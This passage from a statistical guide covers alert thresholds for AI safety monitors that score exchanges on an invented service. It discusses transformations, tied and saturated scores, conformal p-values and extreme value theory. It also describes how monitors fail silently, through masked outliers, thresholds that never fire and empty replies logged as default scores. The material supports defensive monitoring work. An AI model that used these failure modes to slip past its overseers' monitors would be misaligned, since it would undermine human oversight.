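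for x < 0: −((1 − x)^(2−λ) − 1)/(2 − λ), or −ln(1 − x) when λ = 2

Yeo-Johnson does almost nothing when applied directly to small probabilities at ordinary values of λ, because ln(1 + x) nearly equals x when x is tiny. The operator should use log-odds, or first subtract the median and divide by the MAD.

The usual way to choose λ is maximum likelihood, which finds the value that makes the transformed data look most like a normal sample. This is also common outside AI. For example, *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), a study of battery faults, used Yeo-Johnson on lognormal measurements before applying standard-deviation rules.

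Maximum likelihood chooses the transformation that best fits all the points, including the outliers. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2020), in *Transforming variables to central normality*, illustrate this with the fuel economy of 297 cars. Most of the values were already close to normally distributed, but three plug-in cars had far higher ones. Maximum likelihood gave λ = −0.11, nearly a log transformation, which brought those three cars closer to the rest but made the distribution of the other cars skewed. A fit that resisted outliers gave λ = 0.84, nearly no transformation.

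A negative λ can also cap the transformed scores. At λ = −1, Box-Cox becomes 1 − 1/x, so scores of 100 and 10,000 become 0.99 and 0.9999, and no score can reach 1. If the alert threshold is the median plus three spreads and that equals 1.2, the monitor will never raise an alert.

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw's remedy starts with a rough estimate of λ, using a criterion that limits the influence of any single point. For this step they replace the compressed end of the transformation curve with a straight line, which makes outliers less likely to be hidden. They then transform the data, set aside every point more than 2.58 robust standard deviations from the centre, and estimate λ again by maximum likelihood from the rest. They do this second step twice. The method breaks down when badly placed outliers make up about 15% of the data. On clean lognormal data, the share of points beyond the cutoffs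 approached the expected 1% as samples grew to a million. This is a favourable test, because Box-Cox can make lognormal data exactly normal. Even then, half of that 1% lies in the upper tail, and this half alone is ten times the invented service's target.

In *Robust normality transformation and outlier detection in diverse distributions*, Parlak, Saluja and Mejia (2025) got worse results from this method. They simulated samples of 500 from three skewed distributions and added outliers. Even with only 5% outliers, the robust Box-Cox fit consistently left them below the threshold. Parlak and colleagues attribute this to the estimates of centre and spread used to decide which points to set aside. The outliers' position probably matters too. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw's main tests placed outliers as far as ten standard deviations out, while those in Parlak and colleagues' simulations began just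 beyond three, where they are harder to recognise.

Such masking is a minor danger in a calibration set drawn from all traffic, because only 0.01% of the invented service's exchanges are harmful. The danger is much greater in a small test set that the operator has enriched with attacks.

Parlak and colleagues propose a more flexible curve, the sinh-arcsinh transformation, with separate parameters for location (μ), scale (σ), skew (ν) and tail weight (τ):

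z = sinh(τ × arcsinh((x − μ)/(στ)) − ν)

The method removes suspected outliers, fits the curve to the rest, marks every point beyond three standard deviations as an outlier, and repeats until the list of outliers stops changing. It found outliers more reliably, but its false positive rate was 1–2%, compared with a nominal rate of about 0.14% for positively skewed data and 0.27% for the rest. On the invented service, that would be 10,000 to 20,000 false alarms a day. The rate is too high because the method also removes some ordinary high values and so underestimates the tail. An operator who discards the top scores without reading them makes a similar error.

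The choice of transformation can change the threshold several-fold. The two highest prices among the same 297 cars were about £990,000 and £1.14 million. The robust Box-Cox fit gave a threshold of £1,370,911 and flagged no cars. The sinh-arcsinh method gave £315,565 and flagged five. When Parlak and colleagues took logs of the prices first, the sinh-arcsinh method gave £931,745 and flagged two.

### Adjusting the spread instead

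Another approach leaves the scores unchanged and measures the spread above and below the median separately. In its simplest form, the upper spread is 1.4826 × (upper quartile − median), which equals the standard deviation on normal data. *Outlier identification for skewed and/or heavy-tailed unimodal multivariate distributions* (Verardi and Vermandele, 2016) uses this version. Rousseeuw and colleagues refine it by using all the values above the median and limiting how much each can contribute. For 8,962 family incomes, the refined method gave an upper spread of $58,681 and a lower spread of $35,737, whereas the scaled MAD gave $42,650 for both sides. The refined estimate can fail completely once a quarter of the data are outliers, but a monitor's benign traffic is likely to contain far fewer.

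For the lognormal scores, the simple upper spread is 1.43 and the threshold is 1 + 3 × 1.43 ≈ 5.28. This cuts the share of scores flagged from 9.7% to 4.8%, still about 35 times the expected 0.135%. The rule now matches the spread of the upper half of the bulk, but it still assumes that the tail beyond it thins out as fast as a normal tail. Rousseeuw and colleagues avoided this assumption by taking logs of their outlyingness values before setting a cutoff.

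Hubert and Vandervieren's adjusted boxplot moves the fence according to a measure of skewness called the medcouple, M. To compute it, take every pair of one value above the median and one below, subtract the lower value's distance from the median from the upper value's, and divide by the gap between the two values. M is the median of these results. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for symmetric data. For right-skewed data, the upper fence, as set out in R Documentation's *Statistics for Skewness-adjusted Boxplots*, is

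upper quartile + 1.5 × e^(3M) × interquartile range

The lognormal scores have an M of about 0.40, so the fence moves from 4.14 to about 9.2 and the share flagged falls from 7.8% to 1.3%. For left-skewed data, e^(4M) replaces e^(3M).

Hubert and Vandervieren chose the constants 3 and 4 by running simulations to find fences that left about 0.7% of clean data outside, counting both ends. Verardi and Vermandele point out three limits: an operator who wants a different rate has to repeat the simulations, the tuning covered only distributions with M below 0.6, and the fence does not adjust for heavy tails. The first limit alone rules out the method for a service that needs an FPR of 0.05%.

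The table compares the rules on lognormal scores and on a more skewed version whose logs have a standard deviation of 2. The final row shows the results of applying the rule to the logs of the scores.

| Rule | Normal data | Logs with SD 1 | Logs with SD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 0.135% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Median + 3 scaled MADs | 0.135% | 9.7% | 21% |
| Boxplot fence | 0.35% | 7.8% | 13% |
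| Median + 3 upper spreads | 0.135% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Skew-adjusted fence | 0.35% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations of the logs | – | 0.135% | 0.135% |

More skew makes most of the rules worse, but it lowers the mean rule's alert rate because a few very large scores inflate the standard deviation. If the logarithms of the scores had a standard deviation of 3, the rate would be 0.04%, below the target. So an operator cannot correct for skew by assuming that the mean rule always flags too much.

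### Ranks, and what no transformation can change

Converting scores to ranks removes their skew. The operator sorts n calibration scores and replaces the score in position r with the share (r − 0.5)/n. If a bell shape is useful, the operator then converts each share to the matching normal quantile, which gives a close to normal distribution whatever the original shape, provided there are few ties.

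Converting scores to ranks discards the distances between them. The top score out of 10,000 becomes 3.89, whether it was barely above the next one or a thousand times larger. For this reason, Parlak and colleagues reject ranks for finding outliers. The loss matters less for setting an alert threshold, because a new score's rank among past benign scores indicates how rare it is, and an operator can turn that rank directly into a p-value. But every new score above the largest past one gets the same rank, so ranks cannot show how far beyond the calibration set a score lies.

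An increasing transformation always gives a higher score a higher value, so it never changes the order of the scores. If 500 benign exchanges score above 0.976, the same 500 have log-odds above 3.7. The AUROC and the TPR at each FPR stay the same. A threshold set at the 99.95th percentile raises the same alerts on either scale, apart from small differences if the software interpolates between two scores. Rescaling will not help if a monitor gives disguised attacks lower scores than ordinary questions.

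The scale does matter for methods that use distances between scores, such as rules based on means and spreads, fitting a curve to the tail, and averaging the scores of several monitors. Suppose two monitors give one exchange 0.5 and 0.99, and another 0.7 and 0.8. The plain averages are 0.745 and 0.75, so the second exchange ranks slightly higher. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 0.91 and 0.75, so the first ranks much higher. Averaging log-odds gives more weight to scores close to 0 or 1, which is a disadvantage if the monitor giving such a score is wrong. For scores of 0.0001 and 0.99, the plain average is 0.495, but the log-odds average converts back to 0.09.

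The simplest benefit of log-odds is more readable charts. A histogram of raw scores is one tall bar at 0, while a histogram of log-odds shows the shape of the main group of benign scores, any second hump, and how far each is from the threshold.

A chart that looks normal can still mislead about the tail, because it mostly shows the centre. Suppose the log-odds of 99% of benign exchanges follow a normal distribution, and the other 1%, perhaps questions about computer security, have the same centre but three times the spread. That 1% would barely move the quartiles, and a histogram would still look normal. But a threshold computed from the median and quartiles to give an FPR of 0.05% would actually give about 0.18%, or 1,800 false alarms a day instead of 500.

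The same weakness affects more elaborate fits. Verardi and Vermandele model skew and tail weight with the flexible Tukey g-and-h family of distributions, and let the user choose the alert rate. They estimate the curve from the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. This protects the fit from outliers, but any estimate of the 99.95th percentile is extrapolated from the 90th. An operator who has enough scores should count how many exceed the threshold instead of relying on the fitted curve.

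Simple rules for setting a threshold can fail even when a perfect threshold exists. In *FourStat*, Hadian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for detecting anomalies in time series from scores on training data, using only cases where some threshold would have caught every anomalous event without a false alarm. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) between 0.06 and 0.62, depending on the type of anomaly. Thresholds at a high quantile did little better for most types, so skew was not the only problem. Both rules may have failed because they were calibrated on the data used to train the models.

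### Saturated scores and ties

Transformations can't separate exchanges that have the same score, and rounding often gives different exchanges the same score. If a logging system keeps three decimals, every score below 0.0005 becomes 0 and every score above 0.9995 becomes 1, so all detail beyond log-odds of about ±7.6 is lost. Low-precision arithmetic can also round scores before they are logged. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI systems, the sigmoid returns exactly 1 once the raw value exceeds about 6.2.

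The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so software often clips the scores, for instance replacing 0 with 0.001 or 0.000001. The replacement value is arbitrary, but it can determine the threshold. Suppose half of the scores are 0 and the other half have log-odds of about −4. Under the mean-plus-three rule, the threshold is a score of 0.25 if the zeros are replaced with 0.001, and 0.997 if they are replaced with 0.000001.

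Robust rules fail in a different way when more than half of the scores are equal. The MAD is then 0, so the threshold equals the common value and every exchange that scores above it raises an alert. This is a realistic risk when language models are used as monitors. When Leong asked 19 language models to rate risk from 0 to 1, 15 gave exactly 0 to all 20 benign prompts.

Tied scores at the maximum can stop a monitor from raising any alerts. If 0.1% of benign scores are exactly 1, then a threshold set at the 99.95th percentile is also 1, and no score can exceed it. Alerting on scores equal to the threshold would flag all 1,000 of those benign exchanges a day, twice the target.

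Ratings from 0 to 10 leave the operator with very few possible thresholds. If 0.03% of benign exchanges get a 10 and 0.4% get a 9, alerting only on 10s produces 300 false alarms a day, and including the 9s produces 4,300. No transformation can create a threshold in between, because equal ratings stay equal. The operator could alert on a random 5% of the 9s, which would bring the FPR to 0.05%. That is reasonable for choosing what reviewers read but hard to justify for blocking, since two identical exchanges could be treated differently.

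A better solution is to use more information to break the ties. If the operator can see the probabilities the model assigned to each rating, they can average the ratings, weighted by those probabilities, to get a finer score. For example, a 60% chance of 9 and a 40% chance of 10 becomes 9.4. A second monitor can also rank the 9s. Either change creates a new score, so the operator has to test its TPR and set a new threshold.

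### Failed outputs recorded as scores

A monitor sometimes returns no usable score because the request timed out, the model refused, or the reply contained no number. Software that expects a number may then fill in a default, which makes the failure look like a real score.

Leong asked three reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they answer, to rate the risk of 50 harmful and 50 benign prompts under a limit on output tokens. The models were o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 16 tokens, none of them returned a valid score in 100 attempts, because the hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance and left the visible reply empty. At 500 tokens, they returned valid scores for 100, 100 and 99 prompts and separated harmful from benign perfectly.

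Nothing in the system reported an error. In an earlier test with the 16-token limit, Leong's software had recorded empty replies as 1.0, so 12 of 31 models seemed to rate every prompt as extremely dangerous. Leong first suspected the models' training. If the default had been 0, every harmful prompt that got an empty reply would have passed as safe.

Failures can also be more common on harmful exchanges than on benign ones. For half of its replies to be valid, o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens on simple benign prompts, but about 117 on harmful prompts with an attack string attached. At 80 tokens, only 13% of the harmful prompts got a valid score, while the fitted curve implies that nearly all the benign ones would. An operator who tested that limit on ordinary traffic would see almost no failures. The harmful prompts were also longer and contained the attack string, so it is unclear whether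 harmfulness itself caused the difference, but real attacks are often long and strange too.

More tokens do not always produce a valid score. When Leong repeated the test with at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still returned none for any of ten harmful prompts. An operator could treat an empty reply as suspicious, although Leong did not test this.

Even a low failure rate can spoil a threshold. If 0.1% of the invented service's exchanges fail and the software records them as 1, those 1,000 entries fill the top of the calibration set, so the 99.95th percentile is 1 and the monitor raises no alerts. Recording them as 0 barely affects the threshold but leaves 1,000 exchanges a day unmonitored. Misread replies can distort the threshold even more. Leong's records included a score of 1945.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. One such value among 20 scores, with the rest at 0, would raise the mean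 plus three standard deviations to about 1,370.

The operator should store the raw log-odds before any sigmoid, rounding or clipping, in at least 32-bit precision. For a language model that answers "Safe" or "Unsafe", the equivalent is the log-probability of "Unsafe" minus that of "Safe". The operator can compute any other scale from these values later, but cannot recover detail lost to rounding. If scoring fails, the score should stay blank and a separate field should give the reason, such as a timeout, an empty reply, a refusal or a number outside the permitted range.

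Exchanges that the monitor fails to score also need a rule. The system can retry them with a higher token limit, then pass any that still fail to another monitor or a reviewer. The operator should track the failure rate separately for each type of traffic and for known attacks. A harmful exchange that goes unscored and then passes unchecked counts as a miss. If a fifth of harmful exchanges pass this way and the monitor catches 80% of the rest, the real TPR is 64%.

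## Setting the threshold from past scores, with a stated confidence

An operator can set a threshold directly from a set of benign scores. For a target FPR of 0.05% and 10,000 scores, the threshold is the fifth-largest score, because 0.05% of 10,000 is five. This threshold, which statisticians call an empirical quantile, requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. However, the FPR on future traffic will rarely be exactly 0.05%, because a different sample of 10,000 benign exchanges would have a different fifth-largest score.

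Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested how often such thresholds meet their target. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 examples, about half of them benign. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the benign examples exceeded. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which estimates the FPR on several parts of the data in turn and averages the results, did no better. Thresholds for a real detector also landed above and below the target. For *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), which detects text written by language models, thresholds aimed at 1% gave FPRs between 0.80% and 1.30% on different test sets.

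### How far the FPR can stray from the target

For each benign calibration score, consider the share of all benign traffic that scores higher. If the scores are independent and continuous, so that ties do not occur, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, since a random benign exchange is as likely to fall in the top 1% as in any other 1%. A threshold at the j-th largest of n scores has an FPR equal to the j-th smallest of these n shares. The j-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers follows a Beta distribution, so

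FPR ~ Beta(j, n − j + 1), with mean j/(n + 1)

With the threshold at the fifth largest of 10,000 scores, the mean FPR is 0.05%, as intended. But the FPR has a 90% chance of lying between 0.020% and 0.092%, or about 200 to 915 false alarms a day on the invented service, and a 44% chance of exceeding 0.05%.

The spread depends mainly on how many calibration scores lie near or above the threshold. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, note that the standard deviation of the FPR, relative to its mean, is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where α is the target. Here nα is 5, so the relative spread is about 45%. With the same 10,000 scores and a 1% target, it would be 10%. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, stress that an operator gets a single draw from this distribution, because one calibration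 set gives one threshold and one FPR.

### Choosing the rank for a stated confidence

An operator who wants to be 95% confident that the FPR is at most α has to use a higher-ranked score than the empirical quantile. To find the right rank, let q be the unknown score that exactly a share α of benign traffic exceeds. The j-th largest calibration score gives an FPR above α only if it lies below q, and that happens when fewer than j of the n scores exceed q. Each score exceeds q with probability α, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution:

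P(FPR > α) = Σ C(n, i) × α^i × (1 − α)^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to j − 1

The operator picks the largest j for which this probability is at most a chosen risk δ, such as 5%. That gives the lowest threshold, and so the highest TPR, that the stated confidence allows.

Tong and colleagues use this rule for Neyman-Pearson classification, which aims to miss as few harmful cases as possible while keeping the FPR under a fixed limit. They train the classifier on half of the benign examples and use the other half to set the threshold. In their simulation, the rule raised the share of thresholds that met the 5% limit from about half to at least 95%.

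The strictest choice is j = 1, the largest score. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)^n, and setting it to at most δ gives the smallest usable calibration set:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For 95% confidence, this comes to 59 scores for a 5% limit, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 5,990 for 0.05%, or roughly 3/α. For 99% confidence, it is roughly 4.6/α, which is about 9,200 scores for a 0.05% limit.

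With fewer scores than this, the rule gives no threshold. Gao had only 23 independent benign tasks to calibrate a monitor for an agent that uses a web browser, but a 10% FPR limit requires 29. The procedure therefore set the threshold to infinity, and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao did not count the resulting FPR of zero as a success. Tehabsim and colleagues set some of their thresholds for a 1% FPR on 200 prompts, which is also below the minimum. Even setting the threshold at the highest of the 200 scores would leave a 13% chance that the FPR exceeds 1%.

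Suppose again that the operator of the invented service has 10,000 benign scores and a limit of 0.05%. The chance that none of the scores exceeds q is 0.7%, that at most one does is 4.0%, and that at most two do is 12.5%. The operator can therefore use the second largest score but not the third.

A cruder rule keeps the empirical quantile as the threshold and adds a margin of error to the guaranteed FPR. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a version based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). At 10,000 scores and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.36 percentage points, so a threshold aimed at an FPR of 0.05% guarantees only that the FPR is at most 1.41%. The margin is wide because it has to hold at every possible threshold at once, including those in the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is largest.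 Shrinking it to 0.05 percentage points would take about 7.4 million scores.

The binomial calculation can also bound the FPR of a threshold that the operator has already chosen for other reasons, such as costs. The operator counts how many fresh benign scores exceed the threshold and computes the highest FPR compatible with that count, known as the Clopper–Pearson upper limit. If five of 10,000 fresh scores exceed the threshold, the 95% limit is 0.105%. Trying many thresholds on the same scores and keeping the most convenient one would make this limit too optimistic. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem when choosing how uncertain a language model must be before it declines to answer. They propose candidate thresholds on one half of the data and test them on the other half from strictest to loosest, stopping at the first that fails.

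### What the caution costs in detection

A threshold set at the second largest of 10,000 scores has an average FPR of 0.02%, less than half the permitted 0.05%. A higher threshold also misses more harmful exchanges. To estimate the loss, suppose that the log-odds of benign and harmful exchanges follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that an FPR of 0.05% gives the strict threshold's TPR of 80%. The table applies the binomial rule at 95% confidence to calibration sets of different sizes. Each row shows the TPR that these curves give at the row's average FPR.

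| Benign calibration scores | Threshold | Average FPR | False alarms per day | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,990 | largest | 0.017% | 167 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 2nd largest | 0.020% | 200 | 72% |
| 100,000 | 39th largest | 0.039% | 390 | 78% |
| 1,000,000 | 464th largest | 0.046% | 464 | 79% |

With 10,000 past scores, setting the threshold cautiously makes the service miss about eight exchanges a day that it would otherwise catch, but with a million scores the loss is less than one a day. Reviewers reading from the highest score down would stop at the 464th benign exchange.

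One probe in Gao's results predicted whether a small language model would refuse a request, and 372 independent requests were available to set its threshold. For a 10% FPR limit at 95% confidence, the binomial rule picked the 28th largest score, whereas the plain quantile would be about the 37th. The binomial threshold had a TPR of 77.8% and an FPR of 8.7% on the test data. An uncertified threshold aimed at 10% had a higher TPR, 81.3%, but its FPR was 11.4%.

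Labelling only a small random sample can make detection impossible. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) compared ways of using 50 labels on a calibration set that contained some unnoticed outliers, the equivalent of harmful exchanges. The target FPR was 1%, and results were averaged over six sets of images. Fifty randomly chosen and labelled images were too few for that target, so the detector flagged nothing. When 3% of the full calibration set were outliers, using the set unchanged gave an FPR of 0.5%. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring images and removing only the confirmed outliers raised the FPR to 1.0% and increased detection by about half. Deleting the top 3% without labelling them raised the FPR to 2.7%.

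### Ties and repeated users

The binomial rule still holds when scores are tied, as long as only scores strictly above the threshold raise alerts. But ties make the true FPR lower than the calculation assumes, sometimes much lower.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, measured how much tied scores reduce phishing detection. They set thresholds for a 1% FPR directly from the ranked scores of 2,000 legitimate emails, with no added safety margin. A fine-tuned classifier with 1,176 distinct scores caught 99.5% of phishing and spam. GPT-4o, asked for a probability, gave only ten distinct values. The only one that worked as a threshold within the 1% target gave an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 56.4%. The next lower threshold would have caught far more but exceeded the target.

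Finer scores raised the TPR. When the team sampled GPT-4o's answers with some randomness, using a single answer per email gave 33 distinct scores and a TPR of 28.5%. Averaging three answers per email gave 105 distinct scores and a TPR of 73.2%. The FPR was about 0.5% in both cases.

Bista and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4 had an FPR of 4.0% when they chose its threshold on a separate validation set, and 0.8% with the conformal method. This comparison probably overstates the conformal method's advantage. The validation set held 1,705 legitimate emails, far too many for chance alone to raise the FPR from 1% to 4%. Either the validation emails differed from the test emails or the two methods treated scores equal to the threshold differently.

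Repeated users are a bigger problem than ties because they make the operator overconfident. Ramos and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which b independent sources each contribute m identical scores. The n = b × m scores then behave like b independent scores. Suppose the invented service's 10,000 calibration scores come from 1,000 users who each sent ten near-identical exchanges. The threshold is the second largest score, which comes from the same user as the largest, so it is effectively the largest of 1,000 independent scores. The average FPR is then 0.1%, and the chance that the FPR exceeds 0.05% is 61%, although the operator believes it is 4%.

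Real users vary their messages, so the effective sample would be between 1,000 and 10,000. When checking whether the sample is large enough, it is safest to count users, or whatever unit can be treated as independent. If the limit applies to conversations, the operator can follow Gao and keep only the highest benign score from each one. Ten thousand exchanges in conversations of ten then give 1,000 maxima, which is enough to guarantee with 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of harmless conversations raise an alert, again with the second largest value as the threshold.

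### Conformal p-values

A threshold gives a yes-or-no answer. A conformal p-value instead expresses how a new score ranks among the benign calibration scores:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If two of 10,000 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 3/10,001, or about 0.03%. If none are, p is 1/10,001, the smallest possible value.

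Among the n calibration scores and the new score, each score's rank is the number of scores at least as high as it, including itself. The new score's p-value, p, is its rank divided by n + 1. For a benign exchange, the probability that p is at most α is itself at most α. The proof requires only that the new score and the calibration scores are exchangeable.

At most k scores can have a rank of k or less. All the scores with such a rank are at least as high as the lowest of them, so they all count towards its rank, which is at most k. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance that its rank is k or less is at most k/(n + 1). Choosing k as the largest whole number not above α(n + 1) completes the proof. The proof does not require continuous scores, and ties can only make the p-value larger than necessary.

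Alerting when p ≤ α is the same as alerting when the score exceeds the k-th largest calibration score. With 10,000 scores and α = 0.05%, k is 5, so the threshold is again the empirical quantile. The p-value therefore adds no detection power, but it puts all monitors on a common scale, where 0.05% means the same thing whatever their raw scores look like.

The common scale also works across kinds of traffic if each kind has its own calibration set. *GridAnchor* (2026) checks claims made by language-model agents running an electricity grid. It sorts the claims into six classes, such as load forecasts and voltages, and ranks each claim only against past claims of its class. Splitting the calibration data this way leaves a smaller sample for each class. If 1% of the invented service's 10,000 calibration exchanges have very long prompts, that group has only 100 scores, and no exchange in it can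 get a p-value below about 1%.

### Averaged over calibration sets, or for the set in hand

The proof treats both the calibration set and the new exchange as random, so the guarantee is an average over all the sets the operator might have drawn. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with many practitioners who each collect their own calibration data. Their FPRs average at most α, but those with an unlucky set get too many false alarms for as long as they use it. With 10,000 scores and a 0.05% target, 44% of practitioners would exceed the target.

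The binomial rule gives the stronger guarantee, that at least 95% of practitioners are within the limit. Both kinds of guarantee are older than machine learning. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) relates them to two kinds of tolerance region in classical statistics, one guaranteed on average and the other with a stated probability.

| For an FPR of 0.05% | Averaged guarantee | 95% guarantee for the set in hand |
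|---|---|---|
| Smallest calibration set | 1,999 | 5,990 |
| Threshold with 10,000 scores | 5th largest | 2nd largest |
| Chance that the FPR exceeds 0.05% | 44% | 4% |
| Assumption | exchangeable scores | independent scores |

The difference in assumptions matters when the same users appear repeatedly in the data. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) gives a conformal method for grouped data, such as several measurements of the same subject. The method restores the averaged guarantee but does not by itself provide the stronger one.

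The guarantee an operator needs depends on how soon they would notice an error in the threshold. If the threshold feeds a review queue, an FPR of 0.09% instead of 0.05% produces about 400 extra alerts on the first day, and the operator can then correct the threshold. If the monitor blocks replies and nobody reviews the blocks, the error can persist for months, so the stronger guarantee is worth a few missed cases.

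The binomial rule covers one limit chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen confidence, they are valid at every level at once, which lets an operator choose α after seeing the scores. With 1,000 calibration scores and 90% confidence, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8% and the smallest possible p-value, 0.1%, to about 0.46%. With 10,000 scores and the same formula, an exchange would get an adjusted p-value as low as 0.05% only if it scored above the entire calibration set.

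Neither guarantee holds if benign traffic changes or was never like the calibration set. The threshold that gave Gao 18.7% false alarms instead of 10% had come with 95% confidence that the FPR was below 8.9%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of so many false alarms would have been only 0.17%. According to Bista and colleagues, if the two benign distributions differ by a total variation distance of ε (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), the averaged FPR is at most α + ε. This bound is too loose to help a large service much, because with a target of 0.05%, a distance of just 1% would allow an FPR of 1.05%, 21 times the target.

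### Controlling the share of false alerts

A limit on the FPR does not control precision. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the share of alerts that are false. The operator collects the p-values for a batch of m exchanges, sorts them from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ q × k/m

and then flags the k exchanges with the smallest p-values. Here q is the highest acceptable share of false alerts, averaged over many batches. Statisticians call this average the false discovery rate. The reasoning is that a p-value cutoff of t lets through at most about m × t benign exchanges, so if the cutoff is q × k/m, about q × k of the k alerts are false. The cutoff adapts to the batch. It loosens when many exchanges look suspicious and tightens when few do, whereas, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out, simply making every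 individual test stricter also suppresses real cases.

The original proof assumed independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because they all use the same calibration set. If the top scores in that set happen to be low, every new exchange gets a smaller p-value. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still keeps the share of false alerts below q, again on average over calibration sets. Other methods are less robust to this dependence. One example is Fisher's test, which combines the p-values of a batch to decide whether it contains any outliers. With three times as many new scores as calibration scores, its false-alarm rate approaches 20.5% in large samples when the target is 5%.

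For rare harms, the size of the calibration set is the main obstacle. No p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so, as Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, show, the procedure flags either nothing or at least

m / ((n + 1) × q)

exchanges. With 10,000 calibration scores, a million exchanges and q = 10%, that is 1,000. For exchanges with the smallest possible p-value to be flagged on their own, 1,000 of them would have to outscore the whole calibration set. On the invented service, about 100 benign exchanges a day do so on average, along with at most 100 harmful ones. Including the next p-value, 2/10,001, does not help, because it would require 2,000 exchanges and only about 300 would qualify. The procedure would raise no alerts on a typical day, even with a perfect monitor.

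More calibration data would solve this, but limiting false alerts to 10% is demanding because it requires 90% precision, compared with 14% for the strict threshold. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, the service would need about 240,000 calibration scores. The procedure would then flag about 41 exchanges a day, 37 of them harmful, and miss the other 63 harmful exchanges. Small batches need far fewer scores. *GridAnchor* applies the procedure at each step to all the claims in three messages. If these contained 20 claims, 199 calibration scores per class would be enough to flag a single claim at q = 10%.

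Deng and Fu study a way to get p-values below the usual minimum of 1/(n + 1). The operator gives each exchange that scores above the whole calibration set a random p-value between 0 and 1/(n + 1). If the draws are independent, the guarantee on false alerts holds, and the procedure can sometimes flag exchanges when it otherwise could not. But chance then determines which of the top-ranked exchanges raise alerts. Deng and Fu prove that giving the smallest random values to the highest scores can make even a single p-value invalid. They conclude that random draws generally do not replace a larger calibration set.

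The procedure also needs the whole batch before it can flag anything. This suits a daily review queue but not a system that must decide within a second whether to block a reply.

### P-values and the probability of harm

A p-value of 0.05% means that at most 0.05% of benign exchanges are expected to rank that high. It is computed from benign scores alone, so it does not imply a 99.95% probability that the exchange is harmful. That probability also depends on how common harmful exchanges are and how they score.

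Under the same bell-curve assumption, an exchange at the strict threshold has a p-value of about 0.05% and a 1.6% probability of being harmful. If harmful exchanges rose from 100 to 1,000 a day, that probability would rise to about 14%, while the p-value would stay the same. If the monitor scores a kind of attack no higher than ordinary traffic, a small p-value is not evidence of that attack.

For the same reason, p-value cutoffs do not carry over from one service to another. Bista and colleagues suggest clearing emails with p above 0.10, sending those between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst and sending those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist. The rest would be blocked automatically, and staff could reverse the block. On the invented service, these cutoffs would send about 90,000 benign exchanges a day to analysts and block about 5,000.

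## Estimating thresholds beyond the largest scores seen

An operator can set a threshold by counting calibration scores only if some of them lie above it. Suppose the operator of the invented service wants a separate threshold for exchanges with very long prompts, which make up 1% of traffic, or 10,000 exchanges a day. An alert suspends the user's account automatically, so the operator chooses an FPR of 0.001%, or about one wrongful suspension every ten days. A day's benign scores would therefore usually include none above the right threshold. For 95% confidence at this FPR, the binomial rule requires about 300,000 scores, which would take a month to collect.

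The whole service produces 300,000 scores in about seven hours, so at that level the operator should wait and count. Scores are scarce for small classes of traffic, new monitors, and slow monitors that read only a sample. They are also scarce when the independent units are users rather than exchanges.

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the probability of values larger than any seen so far. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Dutch sea defences. After a North Sea flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, statisticians had to work out how high to build the dikes so that waves would almost never exceed them.

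### The generalized Pareto distribution

The operator first picks a cutoff t high in the distribution, such as the 98th percentile, to mark where the tail begins. The alert threshold is a separate value, set later. The amounts by which scores exceed t are called excesses.

According to the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, the excesses of almost every common continuous distribution follow one family of curves more and more closely as t rises towards the top of the distribution. The theorem does for extremes what the central limit theorem does for averages, so the operator does not need to know the shape of the whole distribution. The family is the generalized Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an excess is larger than y is

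(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0

The scale σ (sigma) measures the typical size of the excesses. The shape ξ (xi) determines how quickly the tail thins out. At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential, so each step of the same length cuts the remaining probability by the same factor. A positive ξ means a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means scores cannot exceed t + σ/|ξ|.

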